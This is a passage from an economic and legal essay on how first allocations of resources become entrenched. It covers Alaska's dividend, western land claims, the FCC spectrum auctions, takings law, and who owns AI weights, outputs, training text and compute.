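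Another statute now caps the state's yearly draw from the fund at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. For the year to June 2027, the average is $79.9 billion, which allows a draw of about $4 billion. The state must divide this money between the dividend and schools, roads and all other state spending. APFC reports that the draw supplies more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue. Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax.

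Alaska's dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). For 2026 the legislature set it at $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, payable to nearly 600,000 people (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026, *The Friday column*) calculates that the old formula would have paid roughly $3,900. Paying that amount would cost about $2.3 billion and leave $1.7 billion of the draw for public services, while a $1,000 dividend costs $600 million and leaves $3.4 billion.

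Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, calls the difference a tax. It is regressive, because a loss of $2,700 is 9 percent of a $30,000 income but less than 1 percent of a $300,000 income. An income tax could raise the same sum and take more of it from richer residents. But legislators would have to vote for a new tax, whereas they can reduce the dividend by approving a smaller one.

The fund's trustees want to amend the constitution to merge its two accounts, the protected principal and a reserve of earnings that the legislature can spend by simple majority. The merger would make it harder to use up the earnings in a bad year. The legislature would still have to decide how much of each year's draw goes to households.

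## When a first allocation can be changed, and at what price

Alaska's legislature can cut the dividend with a yearly vote, because only a statute sets the amount. It is usually much harder to take back a resource, or the income from it, once somebody holds it. Libecap drew this conclusion from comparing five resources on federal land in the American West:

| Resource | How people claimed it | What governments did | Result, in Libecap's account |
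|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | First possession under camp rules | Congress accepted the rules in 1866 and 1872 | Secure titles and heavy investment |
| Water | First to divert a stream had first right | Western states adopted the custom | Irrigation, city supplies and a growing trade in water |
| Farmland | First to file, up to 160 acres | Congress set the size and kept it too small | Farm failures and decades of slow mergers |
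| Grazing land | First possession, through livestock associations | Congress refused large titles and officials removed fences | Overgrazing, then permanent federal ownership |
| Timber | False farm claims on behalf of lumber companies | Congress limited each claim to 160 acres | Costly fraud, then national forests |

A western cow needed 25 acres or more, so a ranch often needed about 10,000 acres. Ranchers divided the range among themselves, limited their herds and kept outsiders away. In 1878 the explorer John Wesley Powell proposed grazing claims of 2,560 acres, but Congress never allowed more than 640. Once officials began pulling down the ranchers' fences, a rancher could best deter newcomers by letting his cattle eat the grass to the ground.

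Lumber companies got around the limit by fraud. In 1883 agents for the California Redwood Company hired 400 people to claim 57,000 acres. Companies paid about $1,120 for each 160-acre plot, and Libecap attributes $670 to $870 of that to the deception.

He concludes that first possession under local rules worked best. But he judges the rules by the investment and trade that followed, and he says light taxation helped make mining titles secure. Someone concerned with who kept the rent would consider light taxation a drawback. Miners and irrigators also had few rivals when they wrote their rules, as Libecap notes, so they might have done well under other rules too.

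### Why early rules last

Libecap's finding that early rules are hard to correct has stronger support. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice keeps shaping what happens after the reasons for it have gone. People build farms, sawmills and towns around a rule and cannot be sure what they would have under another one, so they oppose a change or demand payment for accepting it.

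In three counties of eastern Montana, drought and debt cut the number of farms by 43 percent between 1916 and 1930, and the average farm doubled in size. Across the Great Plains, farms took more than 60 years to reach a suitable size. Congress raised the limit on homesteads several times, but even the highest limit, 640 acres, was half of what economists later thought a plains farm needed. Libecap finds that corrections to a first allocation usually come late, when most of the rent is gone and the losses are too obvious to dispute.

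Grandfathering is one way to reduce the opposition. Suppose a fishery has to cut its total catch from 100 tonnes to 80. The government could give a boat owner who used to catch 10 tonnes a permanent, sellable right to catch 8. The owner loses some fish but gains an asset, and newcomers have to buy rights before they can fish. Libecap thinks reforms have often needed this kind of concession to pass.

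The concession gives the rent to existing users, and it can start a new race. If boat owners hear that next year's catch will determine their rights, they will all catch as much as they can that year. Regulators can prevent this by basing rights on catches before a date that has already passed, though owners will then argue over which date. Disputes about who should get fishing rights led to a four-year halt on new American schemes from 1996.

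### The royalty that Congress has never charged

Congress has changed the rules for some minerals. In 1920 it moved oil from the 1872 mining law to leases with royalties, and let people who already had valid claims keep them. Presidents had by then closed large areas of oil land to new claims, so Congress could offer the industry access in return. Producers also pay royalties on coal, natural gas, phosphate and sulphur from federal land, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In 2026 they still pay none on gold, silver and copper from claims under the 1872 law.

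Reformers have tried to make a mining royalty easier to accept. According to the campaign group Earthworks, a 2019 bill would have charged 12.5 percent on new mines and 8 percent on existing ones, with an exemption for small miners. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill combines a royalty with limits on new patents, but would still let claimants who had already met all the conditions for a patent take full title to their land, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to modify the requirements applicable to locatable minerals*.

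Struhsacker (2022), in industry testimony to Congress, argued that lawmakers lacked the data to set a royalty and that the oil and gas model would not work for hard-rock mining. It matters a good deal whether a royalty is charged on sales (gross) or on profit (net). If a mine sells metal for 100 and spends 95 to produce it, a 12.5 percent gross royalty takes 12.5 and turns a profit of 5 into a loss of 7.5, while a net royalty at the same rate takes about 0.6. This is a good reason to prefer a net royalty, but it does not justify charging no royalty at all.

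Opponents also warn that a royalty on existing mines would be a taking. After a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) hearing, a witness received a written question about this that described ending the claim system as a "radical step". The legal risk is smaller than the warning suggests, for reasons given below. Politics probably matters more, because a royalty would cost a few companies and western states a lot, while each taxpayer would gain very little.

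Bills that would give miners more access to federal land have advanced further in Congress. In December 2025 the House passed one that would let them use federal land for waste and other support work even where it holds no valuable minerals. Congress Docket's *Mining Regulatory Clarity Act* (2025) shows that the bill had reached the Senate by March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Hardrock Mining Bill From Senate GOP Aims to Boost Production* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Republican senators proposed opening more federal land to hard-rock leasing.

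### Buying frequencies back from broadcasters

By 2010 mobile phone companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using. The US government had given out the original licences for free and for fixed terms, so it could have let them expire. *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017) explains that policymakers rejected both expiry and compulsory purchase. That left voluntary sale, but a phone company needs a whole block of frequencies clear of television, so every station in the block would have to agree, and each could hold out for a very high price.

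The FCC got around this by paying some stations to close and moving others onto the vacated channels. Suppose a city has eight stations, whose owners would sell for 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The FCC wants the block occupied by the four priced at 30, 50, 70 and 80. Buying those four would cost at least 230, and more if any owner held out for a higher price.

If the FCC can move stations, it needs only four of the eight to sell, and any four will do. It starts with a high offer and lowers it until just four are still willing, so a station that demands too much loses the sale. The offer stops at 50, when the fifth-cheapest station drops out. The FCC pays 50 each to the four cheapest, or 200 in total, then moves the three remaining stations in the block to channels that have come free.

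The real auction ran from March 2016 to March 2017 and cleared 84 megahertz, of which phone companies bought 70. Most of these figures come from Benton Institute's *The Incentive Auction "By the Numbers"* (2017) and TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion*:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Phone companies and other bidders paid, after discounts | $19.3 billion |
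| 175 stations received | $10.05 billion |
| Largest payment for one station | $304 million |
| Set aside to help other stations move | $1.75 billion |
| Left to reduce the federal deficit | $7.3 billion |

The sellers received an average of about $57 million each, and another 957 stations had to change channels. Ausubel and his co-authors, who worked on the auction, infer a gain of at least $9.3 billion, because the buyers valued the frequencies at $19.3 billion or more and the sellers valued them at $10 billion or less. That estimate leaves out the cost of moving and any loss to viewers. Only about 13 percent of households with television relied solely on an aerial by then, so the viewers' loss was probably modest and the gain was probably still large.

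### Paying satellite companies to hurry

The FCC had more power over satellite companies in the C-band. In 2020 it used its authority to modify licences in the public interest to order them out of the lower part of the band. The new licensees had to pay for the move. The satellite companies had until December 2025 to leave, but could earn extra money by clearing some areas by December 2021 and the rest by December 2023. All five eligible companies accepted the earlier dates and met both, according to the FCC's *Upper C-Band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026).

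The satellite companies received $9.7 billion on top of their costs, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing*. That is about 12 percent of the $80.9 billion the auction raised, whereas broadcasters got 52 percent of the proceeds from their auction. Unlike broadcasters, who could refuse to sell, satellite companies could only refuse to clear the spectrum early. The bonus may still have been worth paying, because at 5 percent interest, having $80.9 billion worth of licences a year earlier is worth about $4 billion.

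Companies that could not delay the change were paid nothing. The D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, upheld the FCC's decision to exclude from payment three small satellite operators that had no American service to move. One of them had a satellite that could reach only the eastern edge of the United States.

The FCC's July 2026 order for the upper C-band offers satellite companies $6.3 billion in bonuses, of which SES would get $5.607 billion, Eutelsat $504 million and Telesat $189 million. That is about $39 million for each megahertz going to auction, compared with $35 million in the first round. This time the deadlines are mandatory, and the last is in June 2031. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a company that misses the final deadline forfeits both its bonus and reimbursement of its moving costs, and that nobody can claim for lost revenue. The new licensees make these payments,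 but bidders will offer less because of them, so much of the cost falls on the treasury.

### Changes without payment

Congress ended homesteading in 1976, except in Alaska, where it continued for ten more years. Congress paid no compensation, because it left existing claims alone and withdrew only an offer to future settlers. Few people still wanted the offer, since the best farmland had been claimed decades earlier.

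Some existing holders of mining claims lost them under the same statute. It required holders of unpatented claims to file papers with the federal government every year "prior to December 31". The Locke family had bought ten gravel claims in Nevada in the 1960s and earned more than $1 million from them in a single year. They filed on 31 December 1980, one day late, after a government employee had apparently told them that this would be in time. The government declared the claims abandoned. The Lockes could not stake them again, because Congress had removed ordinary gravel from the mining law.

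In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress may attach reasonable conditions to keeping a property right, and that the Lockes had lost their mining claims through their own failure to file on time. The result was harsh, because most people would read the deadline as the end of the year. Such conditions also give governments a cheap way to clear out old rights. The FCC, for example, protects only C-band ground stations whose owners had registered by November 2018 and confirmed their details by May 2019, and in 2026 it again turned away owners who had not.

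New York's electric companies lost their place above the streets after a state law of 1884 required them to bury their wires by November 1885. They resisted, and the state had to pass more laws to get tunnels built. The blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles all over the city, but according to Virtual New York, the companies still resisted. On 11 October 1889 a live wire killed a Western Union worker in front of thousands of people, and his body hung there for more than an hour. The next day the mayor ordered workers to cut down badly insulated wires.

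The companies complained that this left their "large investment of capital" at the mercy of officials. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, the New York Supreme Court answered that the city could remove a deadly hazard at once and that the companies should have inspected their own wires. The state's highest court went further in *American Rapid Telegraph Co. v. Hess* in 1891, holding that the state had given a telegraph company at most a right to use the streets as streets, subject to later regulation, and owed it nothing for removing its poles.

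Beraja and Yuchtman treat the wires as a case in which the first taker lost. The loss was limited because the companies could keep their business and move their wires underground at their own expense. The city paid no compensation, but it could not enforce the law for five years, and people died during that time.

### When the Constitution requires payment

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually measure compensation by market value, whatever the owner originally paid, so a resource that the government gives away can be very expensive to recover. If the government condemned the ski-resort land that a claimant patented for $400, it would owe the land's later value of about $1.8 million.

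The price of changing an allocation depends largely on whether the holder has property. For a licence or permit, courts look at the statute that created it. The Communications Act of 1934 lets licensees use channels but not own them, and under the Taylor Grazing Act of the same year, grazing permits create no right or title in the land. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government condemned 920 acres of an Arizona ranch that was worth more because its owners had permits to graze nearby federal land. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the extra value, so the owner of a ranch worth 100 alone and 160 with the permits would get 100.

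Other laws can still protect a licence. Bankruptcy law, for example, stopped the FCC from cancelling NextWave's licences. But the government paid broadcasters $10 billion mainly for political reasons. The Constitution probably did not require the payment, because the government could have declined to renew their licences.

When the government seizes something a person owns, it has to pay for it. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. The Horne family refused, and officials fined them about $680,000. The Supreme Court held that taking raisins requires compensation just as taking land does. It rejected the government's argument that growers had chosen to sell raisins and could have grown something else. On the same reasoning, a government that made a company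 hand over a fifth of its chips would owe the company the chips' market value.

Regulation that leaves the owner in possession gets a looser test. The owners of Grand Central Terminal in New York wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, which would have brought them at least $3 million a year. The city refused because the station was a landmark. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court weighed three things:

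- how much the rule cost the owner
- how far it upset expectations on which the owner had invested
- whether the government's action resembled a physical invasion or a general adjustment of benefits and burdens

The owners lost, partly because they could still earn a reasonable return from the station. Since 1992, governments have normally had to compensate owners when a regulation leaves land with no economic value, unless nuisance or property law already forbade the use. The test gives governments a lot of room to regulate, but owners and officials can rarely be sure of the result in advance.

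Taxes are easier to defend because, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), taxes and user fees are not takings. The Court also held that a government cannot demand money in return for a permit to develop a particular piece of land unless the demand is related, and roughly proportional, to the harm the project would do. A government also cannot keep more than it is owed. In 2023 the Court held that a Minnesota county had committed a taking when it sold a woman's home for $40,000 to recover $15,000 in taxes and charges and kept the rest. The broad test is whether a law creates a general duty to pay or takes identified property. A bill that required AI companies to transfer shares would therefore be harder to defend than a tax on their profits.

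These tests leave Congress considerable room to charge a mining royalty. It can set any terms for new claims. Existing unpatented claims are property, but the government still owns the land under them, and *Locke* lets Congress attach reasonable conditions to them. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a takings suit by miners who had lost their mining claims by not paying the new yearly fee. A very high royalty might still fail the *Penn Central* test. The government no longer owns patented land, so it could not charge a royalty there, but it could tax the mine.

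### What makes a first allocation stick

- Sunk investment: people who have built something they cannot move will fight harder to keep the right it depends on. Courts also give weight to such investment, as the Mono Lake judges did with Los Angeles's tunnels. It did not save New York's wires, because they were killing people.
- Resale to new buyers: suppose the government gives away a licence that earns 10 a year in rent. At 10 percent interest the first holder can sell it for 100 and leave with the whole gain. The buyer earns only a normal return, so a government that later takes the 10 a year costs the buyer 100 and recovers nothing from the person who got the windfall. The economist Gordon Tullock described this trap in 1975. A government can avoid much of it by charging for the right before anyone resells it.
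- Number of holders: a few large holders can organise easily, but a government can also negotiate with them, as the FCC did with five satellite companies. With more than 2,000 television licences, it needed an auction to stop owners from holding out. Very large groups, such as the farmers of the plains, are hard to buy out and can also vote. A single family with a late form has little power.
- Legal form: full title is the hardest to undo, because the government has to pay market value for it. A claim with yearly duties can lapse, and a licence can end with its term. Holders of weak rights may still get paid if they can delay something valuable, so a government that wants to keep its options open has to use short terms and actually enforce them, which the FCC rarely did with broadcasters.

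## Who owns the returns to AI under existing law

American law has no special rule for who owns the returns to AI. Copyright, trade secrecy, contract and company law settle it between them. Suppose a customer pays an AI company one dollar for some computer code. That dollar depends on a chain of rights:

| Step | Who holds the right | Rule that assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Authors and publishers, though AI companies say they may train on it for free | Copyright, limited by fair use |
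| Model weights | The developer | Trade secrecy and contract |
| Output | Usually the customer, as far as anyone has rights in it | Contract, and copyright if a person wrote enough of it |
| The dollar | The AI company | Contract with the customer |
| Profit | The AI company, once it has paid suppliers, staff and taxes | Company law |
| Dividend or share sale | The shareholder | Ownership of shares |

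Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Patently-O (2026) points out that someone who builds a machine from steel and copper she has bought owns the machine, because she already owned the materials. A developer can claim the disks that hold its weights in the same way, but a thief can copy the weights without taking the disks. Developers therefore rely mainly on trade secret law, which lets them sue the thief but does not stop a rival from training an equally good model. Copyright may not help much, since a computer produced the numbers.

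A company's shareholders have no direct claim to its chips or models. They get cash by selling their shares or when the directors declare a dividend. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that large technology companies with significant AI business, including Nvidia and Alphabet, make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Anyone with $100 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has more than $40 in these companies. But the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares that households hold.

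### Accession: the calf and the cow

Accession, an older rule of property law, gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it came from. A calf belongs to the cow's owner, a crop to the owner of the soil, and interest to the owner of the money that earned it.

Merrill argues in *Accession and Original Ownership* that accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow, is usually more efficient than first possession where property rights are secure. Nobody has to do anything to acquire the calf, so nobody races for it. The farmer who will own the calf also has a reason to look after the cow. Merrill's argument is about efficiency, but accession probably also assigns more new property than first possession, because in a settled economy most new things come from something that somebody already owns.

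The rule that a cow's owner also owns its calf would give code to the owner of the model that wrote it, but this overlooks the customer's contribution, which may be a short request or a whole program to improve. For mixed goods, the law tends to favour the owner of the more valuable input, and a court would struggle to compare the value of a prompt with that of a model. Companies have mostly avoided the problem by contract. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have given customers whatever rights the company has in the output, while restricting use of that output to build competing models.

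Authors could use accession against the developers by arguing that a model grew out of their text as a crop grows out of soil. A Michigan case from 1871 suggests how a court might respond. A man cut timber worth about $25 on someone else's land, believing he had permission, and made it into barrel hoops worth about $700. The state's supreme court held that he could keep the hoops if he had acted in good faith, but would owe the landowner for the timber. *The Accession Insight and Patent Infringement Remedies* proposes using this principle in patent law. Applied to AI, it would let developers keep their models but require them to pay for the text. This is only an analogy, since copyright law governs the text and training does not use it up.

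*Principles of First Title* (Herstein 2010) raises two objections to accession. Accession rewards people for what they already own, which makes the rich richer, and switching to it can hurt people who relied on an older rule. By custom, German peasants gathered fallen branches and owned what they picked up. In the nineteenth century the law gave the branches to the landowner, and wood theft came to account for five-sixths of all prosecutions in Prussia. Requiring everyone to pay for training text could similarly exclude researchers who rely on free access, although the writers who would be paid are often poorer than the companies now using their work.

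*Rethinking original ownership* (Lifshitz, 2016) finds that a mixture of accession and first possession often determines who first owns a new resource. AI looks like another example. Developers took online text much as a miner took gold by first possession, then claimed what they made from it much as a farmer claims a crop by accession.

### Output without a human author

Accession can only assign a right that exists. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, naming his machine as its author. He argued that, under ordinary property rules, he owned the rights in what the machine made because he owned the machine. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that the picture had never qualified for copyright, so he had no copyright to acquire under those rules. An appeals court agreed in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. Under patent law, too, only a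 natural person can be an inventor.

A person can own the copyright in what they add to AI output, such as the selection and arrangement of AI-made images in a book. The US Copyright Office considers a prompt alone normally not enough to give the user copyright in the output. If a customer's AI-generated code has no human author, a competitor who obtains it lawfully may copy it unless a contract or another right prevents it.

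This weakens the customer's position more than the AI company's. The company is paid for running the model, even if nobody owns the answer. Its returns depend much more on keeping control of the weights.

### When nobody can find the owner

Some AI systems might have no known owner and still earn money. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a company whose AI searches for gaps between existing patents and, without being told to, creates a second business that sells medical software. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own an AI that another AI created in this way. Fagan would give the business to the company under the doctrine of accession, because the company supplied the most important input and would invest less if it could lose the results. He thinks splitting the profits would weaken the incentive to invest, although a company that expected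 to keep 90 percent might invest almost as much.

Accession stops working if nobody can trace the system to its creator. An ownerless program that prepared tax returns, for example, could pay no tax itself and undercut rivals that did. Fagan proposes three rules:

- If the AI is on a server that only one firm uses, that firm owns it.
- If it is on a public cloud service, the first person to gain decrypted access owns it.
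- If capturing it would cost more than it is worth, a government or charity offers a bounty.

Fagan opposes making the government the automatic owner, because without rivals it would have little reason to act quickly. But an AI with no owner looks much like one whose owner values privacy, so rewarding people for breaking into ownerless systems would put both kinds at risk. Fagan acknowledges that hacking laws would have to change. A company that had hidden an AI to avoid tax could also arrange to "find" it and gain a clean title. According to Fagan, no dispute over the ownership of such systems has arisen yet.

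### The fight over training text

The first right in the chain is the least settled. Fair use allows some copying of protected work without permission. American judges weigh four factors, and in AI cases they have argued most about whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement was approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills 2026). The settlement is a poor guide to the price of training rights, because Anthropic was paying for piracy. The court in the Michigan timber case similarly distinguished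 between people who take in good faith and those who do not.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week as *Bartz*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed sales of their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both decisions were limited to the facts of each case.

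The first appeal came from a much smaller company, the now-defunct Ross Intelligence. Ross built a tool that answered lawyers' questions with relevant passages from court opinions. It trained the tool on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. Judge Stephanos Bibas thought in 2023 that this training might be fair use, then changed his mind in 2025 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument for June 11 in 1st appeal* (2026)). On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed his ruling for Thomson Reuters (Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026)).

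Madigan writes for a group that represents copyright owners. There are good reasons to doubt that chatbot companies will lose as Ross did. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) points out that Ross's tool did not generate text, that headnotes are relatively uncreative, and that Ross competed more directly with the source of its data than chatbot companies do. Ross conceded on appeal that its product and Westlaw were, at some level, the same to a user (Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*).

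Mills reads the ruling more broadly, as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That rule would cover a lot of news and books. It would also be somewhat circular, because AI companies buy licences partly in case a court requires them, and each licence they buy would make a court more likely to require the next. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California and New York, where most of the large cases are, may follow it but don't have to.

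Those cases include suits against OpenAI by the New York Times, Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Authors Guild. In October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, and Mills reports that they also accuse it of getting around technical barriers. That claim might succeed even if the training was fair use. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concludes that the law was still unsettled on 5 November.

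### Take first, settle later

Beraja and Yuchtman see the dispute over training text as the latest example of an old pattern, in which an innovator takes a newly valuable resource and then fights the other claimants. Their main cases include radio, oil, consumer data and online text.

Search queries and clicks were by-products of running a website until Google began using them to target advertisements in the early 2000s, and Facebook did the same with social data. Neither company paid users for the data. American regulators later fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy, and Europe gave people more control over their data, but both companies kept their advertising businesses.

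Beraja and Yuchtman compare these with innovations that caused no such fight:

| Innovation | Why nobody fought over the resource |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | Sunlight is abundant |
| Plastics from refinery waste | The waste clearly belonged to the oil companies, so DuPont had to buy it |
| Steel, computers | The inputs already had owners and prices |

Refinery waste is the most useful comparison. Like online text, it had no market price until someone found a use for it. But unlike online text, it had a clear owner, so the chemical company paid for it.

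Their model explains when an innovator will take instead of buying. Suppose a resource will yield income worth 100 today, and its other claimants will take five years on average to notice. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the income before they notice is worth 20 and the rest is worth 80. Suppose also that the innovator has an even chance of winning the dispute. If it loses, it gives up the 80 and pays a penalty:

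| Penalty, as a share of the remaining value | Expected gain from taking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 + 40 − 20 = 40 | Take |
| 100% | 20 + 40 − 40 = 20 | Take |
| 200% | 20 + 40 − 80 = −20 | Buy |

An innovator who buys the resource at its full competitive price of 100 gains nothing on the resource itself, so the innovator takes it instead whenever the expected gain from taking is positive. In the model, the hope of this gain can sustain innovation and growth even if competition removes all profit from the final product. Growth and legal conflict then tend to occur together, because a more valuable resource encourages both.

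In some versions of the model, a government gets the best rate of growth by letting the innovator keep everything. Beraja and Yuchtman warn against reading this as general advice, partly because the model treats the resource as free to produce. Oil exists whether or not anyone pays for it, but people may write less if they cannot earn a living from writing.

### Is two-thirds of the profit rent?

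Beraja and Yuchtman try to measure how much of the profit in digital advertising comes from data that companies took for free. If 74 of 100 advertisements are targeted, and an untargeted one sells for 1 and a targeted one for 1.5, revenue is 26 + 111 = 137. Targeting accounts for 37 of that, or 27 percent. If profit is 40 percent of revenue, or about 55, targeting accounts for roughly two-thirds of the profit.

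The calculation leaves out the cost of the engineers and computers that do the targeting. It also assumes that untargeted advertisements would sell for the same price if targeting disappeared, when advertisers would probably bid more for them. Both make the estimate too high. Users also got free search and social networks in return, so "taken free" is not quite right.

The similar figure for broadcasting has a different weakness. Many station owners paid for their frequencies when they bought their stations from someone else.

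They searched ten leading American law reviews for articles on disputes over resources, to see whether conflict follows new resources more generally. Articles about land, oil and minerals were most common around 1900, those about airwaves and airspace later in the century, and those about data from the 1990s. The order fits their account, but the search was loose. An article could count as being about a dispute over digital resources if it contained the words "database" and "claim", which would catch much ordinary legal writing. They also chose their main cases because those cases ended in conflict. A stronger test would start with a list of inventions and check how many led to a fight.

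They also estimate that industries built on spectrum and data accounted for between 8 and 61 percent of American growth since 1963, depending on which industries count and how easily others could have replaced them. That range is too wide to support much. There is better support for the narrower claim that companies have repeatedly taken unclaimed resources and that courts and legislators have often let them keep what they took.

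### How much of AI returns is rent?

Beraja and Yuchtman make no such estimate for AI, and company accounts do not separate rent from the ordinary return on investment. It is possible to work out how much AI would have to earn before its owners as a group received any rent. The Congressional Research Service expects AI investment to pass $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and cites a forecast of about $7.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If investors need a return of 10 percent, the yearly income required depends on how long the equipment lasts:

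| Average life | Needed each year on $1 trillion | Needed each year on $7.5 trillion, if all of it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $264 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 10 years | $163 billion | $1.2 trillion |

This income must remain after paying for electricity and staff. Chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so the true figure probably lies between the two rows. Income below that figure would give investors as a group less than a normal return, however large their revenue. The Congressional Research Service cites Britain's railway mania of the 1840s as one of several earlier booms that ended in losses, though the railways still carried passengers afterwards.

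One company can still collect a large rent while the industry as a whole loses money, because its price is another company's cost. Suppose that out of the customer's dollar, the model company pays a cloud provider 60 cents, and the provider pays 35 cents of that for chips that cost 15 cents to design and make. The chip company's 20 cents is rent, but it appears in the other two companies' accounts as a cost. Rent of this kind goes to whichever supplier is hardest to replace:

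- Chips: if they are scarce, their maker can raise its price until its customers have nothing left above a normal return.
- Cloud: a provider can do the same if it has electricity and buildings that others cannot get quickly.
- Models: a developer earns rent while its model is better than its rivals' for the price.
- Users: if three models are equally good, competition might cut the dollar to 80 cents, and the customer keeps the other 20.

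The customer's 20 cents is a real gain, but it is not part of AI returns, which go to owners. High share prices reflect what investors expect to earn in future, so they do not show who is collecting rent now.

Text seems to account for a small part of AI spending so far. Beraja and Yuchtman note that Meta discussed getting books at $10 each in 2023, while the Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 per book. At the higher price, ten million books would cost $30 billion, or 3 percent of this year's investment. The text could be worth far more than that to developers, since a language model would be worth nothing without it. But models depend on chips and electricity in the same way, so this dependence does not show how much of the profit belongs to authors.

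### If capital replaces labour

AI returns could raise a distribution problem even if none of them were rent. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Thomas Piketty was probably wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality grows without limit unless something interrupts it. Machines needed workers, so as owners accumulated more machines, wages rose and each extra machine earned less. But if AI and robots can do all the work, this limit on inequality disappears.

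Suppose workers earn 60 a year and owners of capital earn 40. If capital can replace workers completely, the return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates. Owners who reinvest everything at 5 percent a year will be earning about 459 a year after 50 years. If workers still earn 60, their share of income will have fallen from 60 percent to about 12 percent. People who start with more capital can also save more of their income, so the gaps between owners widen. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that capital cannot move to avoid it, would be almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

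Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in January 2026 that people will still want things from other people, even when a machine could supply them. This could keep wages up. In the example, if owners spent a tenth of their 459 on human performers, teachers and carers, workers would get another 46. But the owners would still have most of the income and nearly all the wealth, so the reply addresses the fear of poverty better than the fear of inequality.

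It is also unclear how soon any of this might happen. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews models in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, depending largely on how much work machines can do and what still limits production. If some essential tasks still need people, the people who do them could earn more as everything else gets cheaper.

If Trammell and Patel are right, though, the first allocation of AI would matter more than the first allocations of land or radio did. A family that missed the Oklahoma land runs could earn wages and buy a farm later. People who could no longer earn much from work would have to rely on what they already owned, what others gave them, or what a government collected and shared out.

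## How compute and its scarce inputs are allocated

Congress could give away farms in 1862 because the government held the land. No government holds a comparable stock of compute. Companies make chips and sell them to whoever will pay. But a data centre also needs electricity and a site, and some buyers need American permission to get the chips at all. Public rules play a large part in allocating these:

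| What a data centre needs | Who decides | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The manufacturer | Price and supply contracts |
| A grid connection | Grid operators and utilities | A queue, increasingly with deposits |
| Federal land, if it uses any | The agency that manages the land | A lease, usually after competing proposals |
| Permission to export advanced chips | The US Commerce Department | A licence |

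### How the grid queue filled up

A new power station can overload the lines around it, so grid operators study each proposal before the developer builds. The studies establish what new equipment the grid needs and who pays for it. The list of projects under study is called an interconnection queue (Berkeley Lab, *Queued Up*, 2025).

Many grid operators used to study projects one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a line can carry another 100 megawatts, and expanding it would cost $50 million. The first 100-megawatt project connects and pays nothing for expansion, and the second pays the $50 million. An early place could be worth up to $50 million, while applying cost little, so developers applied for many sites and kept the cheapest. When a project dropped out, the operator might have to redo the studies for those behind it.

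By the end of 2022, more than 2,000 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage were waiting to connect to the US grid, according to K&L Gates' *Order No. 2023 Interconnection Reform is Finally Here* (2023). That is about 1.6 times the capacity of all existing American power stations. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from 'inefficient' US grid queues* reports that developers withdrew 78 percent of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2018. Some of these projects resembled the paper satellites in the orbital register, but developers probably intended to build others until they learned how much the grid upgrades would cost.

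### Paying to prove readiness

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served" as the rule for connecting projects to the grid. Under its Order 2023, grid operators study projects in groups and divide the cost of upgrades within each group, as projectfinance.law's *FERC Moves to Break the Interconnection Logjam* explains. Applying a day before a rival in the same group no longer brings much advantage.

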